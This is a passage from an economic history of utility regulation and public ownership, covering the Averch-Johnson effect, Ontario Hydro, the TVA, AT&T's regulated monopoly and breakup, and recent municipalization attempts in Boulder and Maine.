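The company prefers the elaborate station, which costs customers another $1.4 million a year and gives shareholders only $0.3 million more. The commission could refuse to count the unnecessary equipment, but it would need to know nearly as much about power stations as the company does. Setting the allowed return, s, equal to the cost of capital, c, would remove the bias toward capital, but it would also leave the company no reason to economize.

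Averch and Johnson applied their model to telephone and telegraph companies and also found that a regulated company may expand into a second regulated market even at a loss, because the additional capital lets it earn more from its monopoly customers. It can then drive out more efficient rivals.

Customers could still be worse off without regulation, because an unregulated monopoly might choose the simple station and charge $14 million for its power. The size of the distortion also depends on the gap between the allowed return and the true cost of capital, which commissions can misjudge. *Rate of return regulation revisited* (Dunkle Werner and Jarvis, 2026) found that American commissions allow shareholders substantially more than several measures of the cost of capital would justify. When the allowed return is one percentage point higher, utilities own 2% to 4% more capital. Companies also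 choose when to ask for new prices, so allowed returns rise quickly when capital becomes more expensive and fall slowly when it becomes cheaper. The paper estimates the excess cost to American consumers at $7 billion a year.

### Did commissions lower prices?

Until 1962, most economists assumed that state regulatory commissions lowered electricity prices. That year, Stigler and Friedland compared prices across states in the early 1920s, when about a third of the states still had no commission. After allowing for differences in income, urbanization, fuel prices and the use of cheap hydroelectric power, they found that prices were less than 5% lower in the regulated states, a difference that could easily have been due to chance.

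Stigler and Friedland's estimate of the effect of regulation was wrong, as Stigler's colleague Sam Peltzman later explained in Chicago Booth Review (1993). They had labeled each regulated state with a 10 instead of a 1, which made the measured effect ten times too small. They had also used common logarithms instead of natural ones, which shrank it further. With both errors corrected, the data show prices about a quarter lower and output more than half higher in regulated states, but even this large difference was not statistically significant. The data are therefore consistent with either a large benefit from regulation or none, so the study does not support the common claim that commissions made no difference.

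States without commissions were also a poor example of unregulated monopoly, since their cities could still control prices through franchises. And states chose whether to regulate, a choice that their existing prices may have influenced. *Regulatory capture and the price of electricity* (Upadhyaya and Mixon, 1995) tried to account for this by following prices over time and treating regulators' behavior as something prices could influence. It concluded that regulators responded more to the companies' concerns and tended to act when falling prices were reducing profits.

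In 1971 Stigler suggested why regulators might favor companies. If a commission raises a $50 annual bill by 1%, each household loses 50 cents and has little reason even to find out. Across a million households, the company gains $500,000 and can easily afford lawyers and campaign contributions. Peltzman later extended the theory to regulators who also need support from other groups, and Stigler came to accept this. Large industrial customers, for example, have as much reason to organize as the company does.

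State commissions were also limited by geography. By the late 1920s, the 16 largest holding companies controlled more than three-quarters of American power generation through layers of subsidiaries. A commission could inspect the local electric company but had little power over a parent in another state. The parent might charge its subsidiary inflated fees for management and engineering, which the subsidiary could then list as operating costs. Insull's own group of holding companies collapsed in 1932, and Congress put holding companies under federal supervision in 1935.

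### Ontario sells power at cost

Ontario had already taken a different approach. Private companies held the rights to generate power on the Canadian side of Niagara Falls, and manufacturers in smaller towns feared they would get little of it. Adam Beck, a Conservative politician who made cigar boxes in London, Ontario, led them. In 1906 the province created the Hydro-Electric Power Commission, later called Ontario Hydro, with Beck as chairman. Its strongest supporters were businessmen who wanted cheap power for their factories.

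The commission began by buying power from one of the private companies at Niagara and building lines to carry it to the towns, rather than by taking the companies over. Each town voted on whether to join, and then on borrowing money for its local wires. Voters in Toronto and other towns approved the plan by large majorities in January 1907, and the first power arrived in Berlin (now Kitchener) in 1910.

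In 1899, after a two-year campaign, the private companies had obtained a law meant to prevent this kind of competition. It required a municipality to buy its local electric or gas company before starting its own service. American companies, by contrast, wanted protection from forced purchase. Despite this law, Toronto opened a public distribution system in 1911 and competed with the city's private company for about a decade. When opponents challenged the towns' contracts in court, Ontario passed a law in 1909 that declared the contracts valid and stopped the lawsuits. An American state could not have done this so easily, because the US Constitution protects property and contracts.

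"Power at cost" meant that each town paid its share of operating costs, interest, reserves and the repayment of debt. The commission charged an estimated price during the year and settled the difference afterward. It had no shareholders who could gain when the allowed return exceeded the cost of capital or lose money when a project went over budget. Beck's large power station at Niagara, begun in 1917, cost several times the original estimate, partly because he kept enlarging it. By the early 1920s the commission had also bought its main private rivals.

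The same weakness later did far more damage. Ontario Hydro borrowed heavily to build nuclear power stations. The Darlington station alone cost about C$14 billion, compared with a 1970s estimate of about C$4 billion. High interest rates and long delays caused much of the increase. The province then froze electricity prices in the 1990s, so customers were no longer paying the full cost of their power. When the province broke up Ontario Hydro in 1999, the utility had about C$38 billion in debts and other liabilities, but its successor companies were worth only about C$17 billion. Customers paid off part of the difference through a special charge on their bills until 2018.

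Private ownership would not necessarily have avoided this. American utilities, most of them private, canceled 63 nuclear reactors between 1975 and 1980 after similar cost increases. But their shareholders bore some of the losses, while in Ontario the losses fell on customers and taxpayers.

### The Tennessee Valley Authority

The United States government entered the power business on a large scale in 1933, when Congress created the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA). It took over a dam that the government had begun at Muscle Shoals, Alabama, during the First World War. Its job was to build more dams, control floods, make the Tennessee River navigable and sell the electricity. President Franklin Roosevelt also wanted public power projects to serve as a yardstick for private companies. Yardstick competition means using one supplier's costs or prices to judge or discipline another's.

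The TVA sold most of its power to city systems and rural cooperatives, under contracts that fixed what they could charge. A household paid 3 cents per kilowatt-hour for the first 50 it used in a month and 2 cents for the next 150. A family that used 100 kilowatt-hours paid $2.50. At the average American price in 1932, the same amount would have cost $5.60.

The TVA expected low prices to increase demand enough to spread the cost of its dams over many more kilowatt-hours. Extra electricity from a dam with spare water cost very little to produce, whereas Britain's extra telegrams had required more clerks and wires. A federal agency also lent families money for stoves and refrigerators so they could use more electricity.

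Private companies responded by suing, arguing that the Constitution did not allow the federal government to run an electricity business, and they won an order that stopped the TVA from expanding for several months. In 1936 the Supreme Court allowed the sale of power from the Muscle Shoals dam. In January 1939 it dismissed a broader case because the companies had no legal right to be free from competition. Gioino describes how some companies also built "spite lines" only to stop rural cooperatives from forming. A private company could make a cooperative unworkable by reaching a few profitable customers along a road first.

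After the 1939 ruling, the companies had much less reason to refuse to sell. Cities could get federal money to build rival systems, so a company that held out might lose its customers and be paid nothing. In August 1939 Wendell Willkie, the head of the holding company Commonwealth & Southern, sold the Tennessee Electric Power Company to the TVA and a group of cities and cooperatives for about $78.6 million. The TVA took the power stations and long-distance lines, and the local buyers took the wires in their own areas.

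Nebraska went further than Tennessee. Holding companies were buying up the state's small public and private utilities in the 1920s, according to *Reclaiming Democratic Control* (Hanna, 2019), which argues for public ownership. The legislature blocked reform, so campaigners took the question to voters and won in 1930. Later laws made it easier to set up public utilities, and by 1949 the whole state had public or cooperative power.

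Private utilities still deliver about 70% of American electricity, according to the American Economic Liberties Project's *Rate of Return Equals Cost of Capital* (2025). The public utilities' trade association claims in its *2025 Public Power Statistical Report* that they restore power 55% faster than other utilities after major events such as hurricanes. This comparison may overstate their advantage, since many serve compact towns where crews travel shorter distances.

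### Was the TVA a fair yardstick?

A low public price is useful evidence only if the public system's costs were similar to a private company's to begin with, and the TVA's were not. Congress provided most of the money for its early dams, most of it interest-free. The TVA paid no federal income tax, and its payments to states and counties were smaller than a private company's taxes.

The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) built dams that served several purposes at once. A dam that stores floodwater can also drive turbines, and no accounting rule can determine how much of the shared cost belongs to each purpose. The purposes also conflict, because a reservoir should be nearly empty before a flood but full for generating power. The TVA had to decide how much of each dam's cost its electricity customers should cover, and a lower share made its prices look better.

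These differences could have a very large effect. The table shows three versions of a system, each equally well run and each costing $100 million to build.

| Yearly cost, $ million | Private | Public | Public, with 40% of capital charged to flood control and navigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating costs | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Depreciation at 2% | 2 | 2 | 1.2 |
| Taxes, or payments instead of taxes | 2 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
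| Return at 7%, or interest at 3.5% | 7 | 3.5 | 2.1 |
| Total | 16 | 11.1 | 8.9 |

The public price could be 44% lower even though the public managers saved nothing. Part of this gap is a real advantage of public finance, because a government can usually borrow more cheaply. But it can do so partly because taxpayers bear the risk if the project fails. The private companies were right that the TVA's prices did not show what a private company should charge.

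The TVA was more useful as a test of demand. Private managers had long doubted that ordinary families, especially in a poor region, would use enough electricity to justify low prices. Even if a subsidy made the TVA's low prices possible, it did not change how much electricity a family wanted at 2 cents. A private company could therefore learn from the TVA's sales without matching its costs. Willkie's companies cut their own rates, and their sales grew.

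It is harder to show that the TVA lowered prices in the rest of the country. The average household price of electricity fell by a third between 1932 and 1941, or about 4.4% a year, compared with about 3.4% a year over the previous three decades. But general inflation was higher in the earlier period, and after adjusting for it, the price fell about 5% a year in both periods. Any yardstick effect was therefore probably strongest near the TVA's borders, where a private company could lose its customers to public power.

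The subsidy shrank over time. In 1959 Congress stopped paying for new TVA power stations, and the agency had to borrow from investors and start repaying the government's earlier investment. By then it got most of its power from coal, which also made its costs easier to compare with those of a private company.

### What the TVA did for the valley

The people most directly harmed by the first new dam had little say in it. Gioino reports that Norris Dam, in eastern Tennessee, displaced more than 15,000 people from 125,000 acres. Landowners received some compensation, but sharecroppers and tenant farmers received nothing. The constitutional rule of just compensation protects property owners, so a tenant family that owned no land could lose its home and livelihood without being compensated.

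Kline and Moretti (2013), in *Local Economic Development, Agglomeration Economies, and the Big Push*, studied whether the program as a whole was worth its cost. They compared the valley with regions where Congress had considered but never approved similar authorities. Comparing it with the rest of the country would have been misleading, because the valley was unusually poor and might have caught up without the program.

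Farm employment rose strongly at first, but the gains disappeared after the subsidies ended. Manufacturing employment continued to grow faster than elsewhere long afterward, according to the paper's published version (Moretti and Kline 2014). This fits the idea that factories become more productive near other factories because they can share suppliers and skilled workers. If so, a temporary subsidy could start growth that continues after it ends.

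A factory that moves from Ohio to Tennessee makes its new neighbors more productive and its old ones less so. Kline and Moretti estimate that these gains and losses canceled out nationally. But the TVA's infrastructure investments also made manufacturing more productive directly, and they found that this benefit alone was larger than the program's cost.

The TVA study is evidence for public investment in a poor region, and only indirectly for public ownership of electricity. The TVA built dams and improved navigation as well as selling power, and the study does not compare it with a private company that received the same subsidies. Rural electrification outside the valley also supports public investment more directly than public ownership. The share of American farms with electricity rose from 11% in 1932 to nearly 80% by 1950, and much of this growth came from customer-owned cooperatives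 that borrowed from the federal government at low interest.

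## The American telephone network, 1918–1984

Politicians proposed for half a century that the United States buy its telegraph and telephone companies, but it never did. The federal government controlled both industries for exactly one year, from 1918 to 1919, while private shareholders still owned them. The American Telephone and Telegraph Company (AT&T) then rebuilt a private telephone monopoly under public regulation, which lasted until an antitrust suit split the company in 1984.

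### The campaign for a postal telegraph

Congress paid for the country's first important telegraph line, which Samuel Morse opened between Washington and Baltimore in 1844. The government did not take up Morse's offer to sell it his patent for $100,000, and private companies built the network. By 1866 Western Union had absorbed its main rivals. That year Congress gave the government the right to buy the telegraph companies' lines at any time from 1871 on, at a price set by five arbitrators. Janson and Yoo (2013), in *The Wires Go to War*, incorrectly describe this as an option that expired in 1871.

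In 1871 President Ulysses Grant recommended uniting the telegraph with the Post Office, which he expected would lower prices and extend service to places that private companies would not serve. Congress split between this plan and a rival one from Gardiner Hubbard, later the first president of the Bell telephone company. Hubbard wanted a single private company to receive special privileges and give the government favorable terms. Neither plan passed. By 1914 members of Congress had introduced more than seventy bills for a postal telegraph, and committees had reported in favor sixteen times, but none became law.

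*A Comparison of the Postal Telegraph Movement* (2000), by the historian David Hochfelder, describes mixed results in Britain and the United States. Britain got a cheap, accessible telegraph, but also a large deficit and a backward telephone industry. The American reformers failed to nationalize anything, but they pressured Western Union into improving its service and encouraged the later movement for city-owned utilities.

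Several differences help explain why only the British campaign succeeded. In Britain, the leaders of both parties wanted the purchase, and the government won the companies over with a very generous price. Western Union could expect only an arbitrators' valuation, so it had reason to resist. American supporters rarely had the president and Congress on their side at the same time. When Postmaster General Frank Hitchcock proposed a government telegraph in 1912, President William Howard Taft rejected it in the message that accompanied the proposal. Taft saw no evidence that the government could do the work more cheaply and did not want so many more people on the public payroll. British newspapers had campaigned for nationalization, whereas the main American news agency, the Associated Press, had favorable contracts with Western Union. American opponents could also cite the British deficits.

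### Telephone competition and its end

After the original Bell patents expired in 1893 and 1894, American telephone companies competed vigorously for about two decades. Thousands of independent companies entered the business, at first mostly in small towns and rural areas that AT&T had neglected. Thierer (1994), in *Unnatural Monopoly*, reports that the number of telephones rose from 4.8 per thousand people in 1895 to 82 in 1910, while AT&T's return on investment fell from 46% to 8%. By 1907 the independents had about half of the country's telephones. In many towns the rival networks did not connect, so a business that wanted to reach everyone needed two telephones.

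That year AT&T's bankers installed Theodore Vail as president. Vail bought up competitors and argued that the country needed a single telephone system. Like Samuel Insull in electricity, he accepted regulation in exchange for escaping competition. The purchases drew the Justice Department's attention, and in December 1913 AT&T agreed to stop buying competing companies, sell its stake in Western Union, and connect the independents to its long-distance lines. The agreement became known as the Kingsbury Commitment, after the AT&T vice president who negotiated it.

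### The takeover of 1918

Albert Burleson, who became Postmaster General in 1913, wanted the government to own the telephones as well as the telegraph. The war gave him an opportunity, because the government had already taken over the railroads in December 1917 and telegraph operators were threatening to strike over Western Union's refusal to accept their union. In June 1918 Burleson asked Congress for control of the telephone and telegraph systems, arguing that a stoppage could damage military preparations and that government control would keep secrets from spies. President Woodrow Wilson endorsed the request, and the House approved it by 222 to 4. The resolution, which Wilson signed on July 16, let the president take over the systems if he considered it necessary for national security, but required control to end when a peace treaty was ratified.

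Wilson had assured Congress that he would use the power only if telegraph workers went on strike. The union had called off its strike, but he used the power six days later. Purple Motes' *Government takeover of all telephone systems* (2010) concludes that no specific wartime need, including the railroads' dependence on the telegraph, clearly justified taking the telephones.

Government control began at midnight on July 31, 1918, and ended at midnight on July 31, 1919. Thierer gives both dates as August 1, which is equivalent. Accounts that give an earlier start in July 1918 date it from the resolution or from Wilson's proclamation of July 22.

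The Post Office had nobody who could run a national telephone network, so Burleson told the companies' officers and employees to carry on as before. In December he handed operations to a board made up entirely of industry executives. Vail had feared that the government would keep AT&T's property, but he soon became Burleson's "confidential adviser" on telephones. The two men already agreed on the main question, since both wanted one national system.

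Vail left the compensation to Burleson, who approved a generous contract in October. The government agreed to

- keep paying AT&T the 4.5% of revenue that its local companies had been paying it;
- set aside 5.72% of the value of the plant each year for depreciation;
- cover taxes, interest and AT&T's usual dividend of $8 a share;
- maintain the property and protect the company from claims for damages.

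AT&T's shareholders would therefore receive the same as before, and taxpayers would cover any loss. Buying the network outright would have cost far more. *Government Assumption of Control over Telegraph, Telephone, and Cable Systems*, a document from the period, values the Bell companies' property at about $1.2 billion and that of the other telephone companies at $400 million at most. It treats the expense of a wartime purchase as the public's main objection to keeping the wires permanently.

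### Higher prices and a strike

Supporters of public ownership had promised lower prices, since the government did not need a profit. Within four weeks Burleson introduced a charge for connecting a new telephone, which AT&T had wanted for years. It was $5 for customers who paid $2 a month or less and up to $15 for others. Burleson justified it as a way to save scarce labor and materials. After the armistice in November 1918 he reduced it to $3.50 but kept it as an ordinary commercial charge. In January 1919 he raised long-distance prices by 20%, with large discounts at night, when the lines were mostly idle. Local prices rose in March. The increases totaled about $50 million.

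The companies' costs had risen too. AT&T's payroll went from $110 million in 1915 to $175 million in 1919, and the price of copper doubled between 1914 and 1917. AT&T was also still expanding, and installed 168,000 telephones in the first quarter of 1919 at an average investment of $150 each. That required about $25 million of new capital when interest rates were close to 7%. A private company would also have asked for higher prices, but customers blamed the government, and Representative James Aswell, who had sponsored the resolution, apologized for it.

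Burleson was no more successful with the workforce. In April 1919 telephone operators in New England, most of them women, went on strike for higher pay. Burleson said that employees could not strike against the government and told Wilson that meeting the Boston union's demands nationwide would cost the telephone companies about $52 million. The operators won a raise after six days. Railroad workers had received large raises and an eight-hour day under federal control, and their unions wanted that control to continue, but the main association of Western Union employees asked Congress to return the wires to their owners.

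State commissions were angry because Burleson had overruled their control of local prices. Courts in ten states blocked about $16 million of the increases. On June 2, 1919, the US Supreme Court ruled 8–1 in *Dakota Central Telephone Co. v. South Dakota* that Congress's war power included the power to set these prices. The decision came too late to help Burleson and gave the states another reason to want federal control to end. AT&T, the independent companies and the state regulators all asked Congress to return the network, and on July 11 Wilson signed a law that did so but kept the new prices in force for up to four months.

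### Who gained from federal control?

AT&T gained the most. Thierer calculates that it received about $42 million of the $50 million in price increases, and writes that the new long-distance prices lasted for years. He also says the government paid AT&T $13 million for losses that were not evident. Janson and Yoo, in a more detailed account, find that the network did lose money under federal control, because costs rose before prices did, and that AT&T gave up $4 million of the $13 million it was owed. The higher prices were therefore worth much more to AT&T than the settlement. Burleson had also overruled the state commissions, which spared AT&T the fixed prices that were ruining streetcar companies at the time.

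Janson and Yoo argue that Burleson also did much to restore AT&T's monopoly. He ordered competing companies to plan mergers and approved 34 of them, and AT&T's acquisitions jumped in 1918. But his policy probably sped up the consolidation more than it caused it. Acquisitions had already risen in 1917, when the Justice Department began to let AT&T buy competing systems if it gave up as many telephones elsewhere. Many independents wanted to sell or divide territory, because competing directly with AT&T was expensive. In 1921, with their support, Congress exempted telephone mergers from antitrust law if federal regulators approved them. AT&T's share of the country's telephones rose from about 55% in 1913 to about 80% in 1934, and most of that period came after federal control ended.

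It is also unclear whether the telephone was a natural monopoly then. An operator could reach only about 10,000 lines on a switchboard, so a growing city needed more exchanges, with lines between them and operators to relay calls. Janson and Yoo show that in 1916 large companies spent more per telephone than small ones. But large companies tended to serve large cities, so this does not show that two companies could have served the same city more cheaply than one. Two unconnected companies with 10,000 subscribers each could avoid the cost of linking their exchanges, but neither company's subscribers could call the other's.

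The year of federal control was a poor test of public ownership. The owners and managers stayed the same, wartime shortages held back new equipment, and everyone knew that control was temporary. It was a better test of guaranteeing a company's profit while leaving its executives in charge. Under that arrangement, the company had little reason to control costs, and the government took the political blame. Janson and Yoo conclude that governments run networks best when technology is stable and little new investment is needed. That is plausible, but a single year under private managers is weak evidence for it.

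The episode still discredited public ownership in the United States. John and Laborie add that the Army Signal Corps' wartime telephone project helped turn opinion against it. Later proposals for a government telephone system attracted little support.

### How the regulated monopoly worked

State commissions set local prices after the First World War. In 1934 Congress created the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to regulate service between states and barred it from regulating service within them. By 1956 AT&T's companies, known together as the Bell System, owned or controlled 98% of the country's long-distance facilities and 85% of its local ones. They bought their equipment from Western Electric, an AT&T subsidiary that made more than 90% of American telephone equipment. Customers rented their telephones from the local Bell company.

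Telephones took decades to reach nearly every American household. According to the University of Michigan's Ford School, 39% of farms had one in 1920, but the share later fell to 25% as rural lines deteriorated because of the Depression. About 37% of American households had a telephone in 1940, 78% in 1960 and 93% in 1980. Rising incomes explain some of this growth. In 1949 the federal program that lent money for rural electricity began lending money for rural telephones too, much of it to cooperatives and small independent companies.

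Regulators helped by setting prices so that some customers paid more and others could pay less. Under Burleson, long-distance prices had become uniform nationwide, so callers on busy routes that were cheap to serve subsidized callers on less-used ones. Later, long-distance callers also paid a growing share of the cost of local lines. Suppose a household's line costs $10 a month and a twentieth of its calls are long-distance. If the cost is divided according to use, long-distance charges cover 50 cents and the household pays $9.50 for local service. If regulators assign $2.50 to long-distance charges instead, the price of local service falls to $7.50. Shifting costs this way made it easier for poorer families to keep a telephone but made long-distance calls artificially expensive.

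The monopoly also paid for Bell Labs, AT&T's research company, founded in 1925. Its scientists invented the transistor in 1947 and the solar cell in 1954, and one of them, Claude Shannon, founded information theory in 1948. In 1950 Bell Labs employed about 6,000 people. A third of them were scientists and engineers, about 1% of the country's total. Because its revenue was secure, AT&T could afford research that might take decades to pay off, and regulators let it recover much of the cost from telephone customers.

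AT&T was often slower to use new technology than to invent it. Independent companies introduced automatic switches in the 1890s, but AT&T did not begin to install them widely until the 1920s.

### The 1956 patent decree

In 1949 the Justice Department sued to separate Western Electric from AT&T and split it into three competing manufacturers. It accused the Bell System of shutting rivals out of the equipment market by buying only from itself and refusing to license patents. The Defense Department considered Bell vital to national security and lobbied against a breakup. Under the consent decree that settled the case in January 1956, AT&T kept Western Electric but had to license all its existing patents without royalties and stay out of every industry except telecommunications.

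The decree opened 7,820 patents, or 1.3% of all American patents then in force. Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, used the decree to test whether a dominant company's patents hold back other inventors. New patents normally cite the earlier ones they build on, so the researchers counted how often other companies' patents cited Bell's. To allow for any general rise in citations after 1956, they matched Bell's patents with other companies' patents of the same age, in the same field and equally often cited before the lawsuit. They then compared the two groups before and after the decree.

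Citations to Bell's patents by other companies rose by 17% over the first five years, or about 1,000 citations in total. The increase was 32% among start-ups and individual inventors but about 6% among large, established companies. The researchers estimate that the extra patents were worth up to $5.7 billion in today's money. Bell built less on its own patents after the decree, but this decline was smaller than the gain elsewhere.

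About 42% of the patents concerned telecommunications, and the researchers found no increase in that field. In the version published in 2020, Watzinger and colleagues report that the lasting gain came entirely from other industries. Other manufacturers could now copy Bell's technology for free, but the local Bell companies still would not buy or connect those manufacturers' equipment. Patents were therefore only one of the barriers to entry in telephone equipment.

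Free patents may not explain all of the 17%. The decree also kept Bell out of computers, electronics and other industries, so start-ups in those industries got free technology and a guarantee that the largest company in the world would not compete with them. Some investors might not have backed them without that guarantee.

### Outside equipment and long-distance rivals

AT&T's rules let customers attach only company-supplied devices to their telephones. They prohibited the Hush-A-Phone, a cup that clipped onto the mouthpiece to keep people nearby from overhearing a conversation. Its maker complained to the FCC in 1948, and in 1955 the commission ruled for AT&T because the device made voices less clear. A federal appeals court overturned the decision in 1956, holding that customers could use their telephones in ways that were "privately beneficial without being publicly detrimental". Tran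 (2019), in *The Myth of Hush-A-Phone v. United States*, considers 1956 a turning point in telecommunications history.

AT&T had a better argument against equipment that connected electrically to the network. A faulty device could send a dangerous voltage down the line or disrupt other people's calls, and one company responsible for everything could find the fault faster. This argument was tested by the Carterfone, a cradle in which a user placed an ordinary handset to link a telephone call to a two-way radio. In 1968 the FCC ruled that AT&T could not ban the device without showing that it harmed the network. AT&T then required customers to rent a protective device from it before connecting outside equipment. In the later 1970s the FCC replaced this rule with technical standards that any manufacturer could meet, which made answering machines, fax machines and modems much easier to sell.

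Long-distance competition began with microwave radio, which needed only a line of towers some miles apart, whereas a wire network needed poles or cables along the whole route. American Heritage credits microwave with ending the natural monopoly in long-distance service. MCI applied in 1963 to build a microwave link between Chicago and St. Louis, and the FCC approved it in 1969. In 1971 the commission opened the market for private business lines to other newcomers.

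AT&T replied that MCI was choosing the most profitable routes and avoiding the cost of serving everyone else. This was partly true, because long-distance prices included a contribution to local service, and a rival that didn't pay it could undercut AT&T even if its costs were higher. But regulators could have charged every long-distance company the same contribution. In a 1973 speech, AT&T's chairman, John deButts, argued against competition and praised the quality and innovation of the regulated monopoly. ProMarket treats the speech as a reason to distrust companies that defend their own monopolies.

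### Did regulators take AT&T's side?

In *The Economics of Regulation*, Kahn points out that a regulatory agency decides who may provide a service. He argued in 1971 that this responsibility changes how regulators think. If service fails, the public blames the commission, and only the existing companies can keep it running day to day. A newcomer offers uncertain benefits and obviously threatens those companies' finances. Honest commissioners can therefore come to treat the companies' interests as the public's, even without the campaign money or lobbying that Stigler emphasized. In *The Passing of the Public Utility Concept*, Kahn later returned to a harsher 1940 attack by the economist Horace Gray, who called it a "delusion" that regulation could reconcile private privilege with the public interest.

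The Hush-A-Phone decision fits Kahn's argument well, since the FCC took about seven years to side with AT&T against the maker of a cup that fit over a telephone's mouthpiece. The states' record fits too, since many commissions refused to let a new telephone company build in an area that already had one. Around the time of the breakup, Noll listed state regulators among the few groups that still favored a regulated monopoly. They had a respectable reason, because the monopoly's high long-distance prices kept local bills low.

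Other evidence fits less well. The FCC decided the Carterfone case against AT&T and let MCI into the market. But when MCI began to offer ordinary long-distance calls in the 1970s, the FCC tried to stop it, and a federal appeals court overruled the commission in 1977. The FCC allowed competition in small and specialized markets but was much more cautious when competition threatened AT&T's main business. Kahn himself is also a counterexample, since as chairman of the federal airline regulator in 1977 and 1978 he helped end its control over routes and fares.

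Kahn's reasoning also applies outside regulatory agencies. The Defense Department relied on Bell for military work and protected it from a breakup in the 1950s. Burleson was responsible for the whole telephone network in 1918 and soon depended on Vail's advice. Kahn's reasoning is therefore a reason for caution about public takeover as well as regulation, at least when the government needs the old managers to keep a service running. The strongest challenges to AT&T came from the Justice Department and the courts, which did not have to run or supervise the network.

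### The breakup of 1984

The Justice Department sued again in 1974, and the two sides settled in January 1982. On January 1, 1984, AT&T gave up its local telephone companies, which became seven independent regional companies. It kept its long-distance business, Western Electric and Bell Labs. The government bought nothing and paid no compensation, because AT&T's shareholders received shares in the new companies.

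The settlement was meant to separate the local lines, which still looked like a natural monopoly, from businesses in which competition could work. A long-distance company needed a local line at each end of a call. As long as AT&T owned those lines, it could give its rivals worse connections or charge them more. An independent local company had no such motive. According to the Cato Institute, the settlement barred the regional companies from most long-distance service, equipment manufacturing and information services for the same reason. They could still sell cellular service, retail equipment and the Yellow Pages.

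AT&T's share of long-distance revenue fell from about 90% in 1984 to about 55% in 1994. Long-distance prices also fell sharply, partly because of competition and partly because regulators moved some of the cost of local lines from long-distance calls to a new monthly charge, which reached $3.50 per household in 1989. The share of households with a telephone rose from about 91% in late 1983 to 93% in 1990, although many people had feared that higher local bills would force poor families to give up theirs.

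The separation did not last. In 1996 Congress opened the way for the regional companies to enter long-distance service, and they soon began to merge. By the end of 2006, four of the seven and the old AT&T belonged to one company, which had taken the AT&T name. It faced competition from cable and mobile networks that had not existed when Burleson and Vail agreed that the country needed a single telephone system.

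## Recent takeover attempts, 2010–2026

In the decades around AT&T's breakup, governments sold more utilities than they bought. Britain began to privatize its telephone company in 1984 and sold the water authorities of England and Wales in 1989, and France sold shares in its national electricity company in 2005. Since 2010 some governments have tried to take utilities into public ownership by forcing a sale, asking voters to approve one, buying out shareholders or waiting for contracts to expire, and some have considered stepping in after an insolvency. These methods differ greatly in cost and success rate.

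### Boulder tries to buy its wires

Boulder, Colorado, wanted its own electric utility mainly to fight climate change. *Boulder Votes to Free Its Electric Company* (Schloredt, 2012) reports that the city's supplier, Xcel Energy, got more than 60% of its power from coal. The city's franchise with Xcel was due to expire at the end of 2010. Boulder Beat's *Muni 101* records that voters replaced the franchise fee, worth about $4 million a year, with a tax that also paid for research into alternatives. In 2011 they narrowly authorized the city to form a utility and condemn Xcel's equipment, which means forcing a sale at a price a court sets.

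Xcel still owned the poles and wires after its franchise ended, and it went on serving customers and collecting their payments while it and Boulder argued. Boulder's voters had also barred the new utility from starting with higher rates than Xcel's and required its revenue to cover its debt payments with 25% to spare. From 2013, they also limited borrowing to buy the system to $214 million.

Xcel's lines also served people outside Boulder, so someone had to decide which equipment the city could take without cutting them off. The state utility commission ruled in 2013 that this decision was its responsibility and that the city could not condemn anything until the commission had made it. Boulder sued for condemnation anyway in 2014, and a court dismissed the case early the next year. The commission gave only partial and conditional approval in 2017. By then the dispute involved other companies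 too. BLDRfly's *Boulder's municipalization effort, explained* (2017) reports that CenturyLink, a telephone company, owned roughly 1,800 of the electric poles, and that IBM was threatening to move its local campus if a five-year trial of city power went badly.

Besides buying the wires, Boulder would have had to pay for new equipment to separate the two systems. Xcel could also claim compensation for power stations it had built expecting to serve Boulder. For example, if the wires were worth $120 million, separation cost $70 million and the claim for power stations came to $60 million, the total would be $250 million. That would exceed the city's borrowing limit, although the wires alone would not.

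By mid-2020 Boulder had spent more than $27 million on its effort to split from Xcel, according to Boulder Beat's *Boulder 101* (2020), and final cost estimates were still at least two years away. The tax that funded the effort would expire in 2022. Canary Media's *As costs rack up in Boulder's push to split with Xcel* put the litigation needed just to learn the purchase price at another $5 million to $20 million.

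In November 2020, Boulder voters approved a settlement and a new 20-year franchise with Xcel Energy. Boulder Beat's *Boulder ends 10-year municipalization effort as voters OK historic deal with Xcel* (2020) reports that the measure led by 3,512 votes, with about 53% in favor and more than 65,000 votes counted. The city kept the right to resume its attempt to create a municipal utility at set points, the earliest after five years, according to Daily Energy Insider's *Xcel Energy, Boulder officials agree to potentially end city’s municipal utility plan*.

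Boulder may have gained something by threatening to leave Xcel, which had promised to cut its carbon emissions by 80% by 2030. In CPR News' *Boulder Ends Decade Long Pursuit Of City-Owned Power Utility* (2020), the head of Xcel's Colorado business attributes the company's change of direction to cheaper renewable energy, but also to its customers' wishes. The 80% target covered many places that had never tried to leave, so Boulder's campaign can explain only part of it. Minneapolis made a similar threat and settled much sooner, in 2014, for a ten-year clean energy agreement.

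### Maine votes on an unknown price

In Maine, campaigners tried to replace the state's two large private electricity companies, Central Maine Power (CMP) and Versant, which delivered 97% of its electricity. Question 3 on the November 2023 ballot would have created a nonprofit called Pine Tree Power to buy both companies. Its board would have had seven elected members and six experts whom the elected members would choose. According to PBS's *Maine voters reject new utilities proposal*, no state with private utilities had ever replaced them all at once.

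Supporters cited frequent outages, high prices and poor customer service, and pointed out that the companies' profits went to owners in Spain and Canada. They also expected a nonprofit to save customers billions of dollars over several decades, because it could borrow cheaply and would have no shareholders to pay.

Those savings depended on the purchase price. Suppose two utilities have a combined rate base of $5 billion, and customers pay $400 million a year, or 8% of it, to cover the owners' return and income tax. A public buyer that borrows at 5% can pay the interest on $8 billion with the same money. Its customers would save $100 million a year if it bought the companies for $6 billion, but would pay $250 million a year more than before if the price were $13 billion.

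The Sun Journal put the likely price of buying Maine's utilities between $6 billion and $13 billion. Concentric Energy Advisors, a consulting firm working for the utilities' side, estimated $8.2 billion to $13.5 billion. The Maine Wire (2023), which opposed the measure, quoted a study for the state's utility commission that found rates would probably rise in the short term because of the cost of financing the purchase. If the companies refused to sell, a court would set the price, but only after the vote, so voters had to commit to buying before anyone could know which estimate was right.

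Maine voters rejected the Pine Tree Power plan in 2023 by 283,401 votes to 122,961, or 69.7% to 30.3%, according to Ballotpedia's *Maine Question 3, Pine Tree Power Company Initiative (2023)*. The utilities' parent companies spent about $40 million on the campaign, roughly $100 for every vote cast, while supporters spent a little over $1 million. Central Maine Power's parent also put a second measure on the ballot in case the first one passed. Voters approved that measure, which required another statewide vote before a public electricity company could borrow more than $1 billion.

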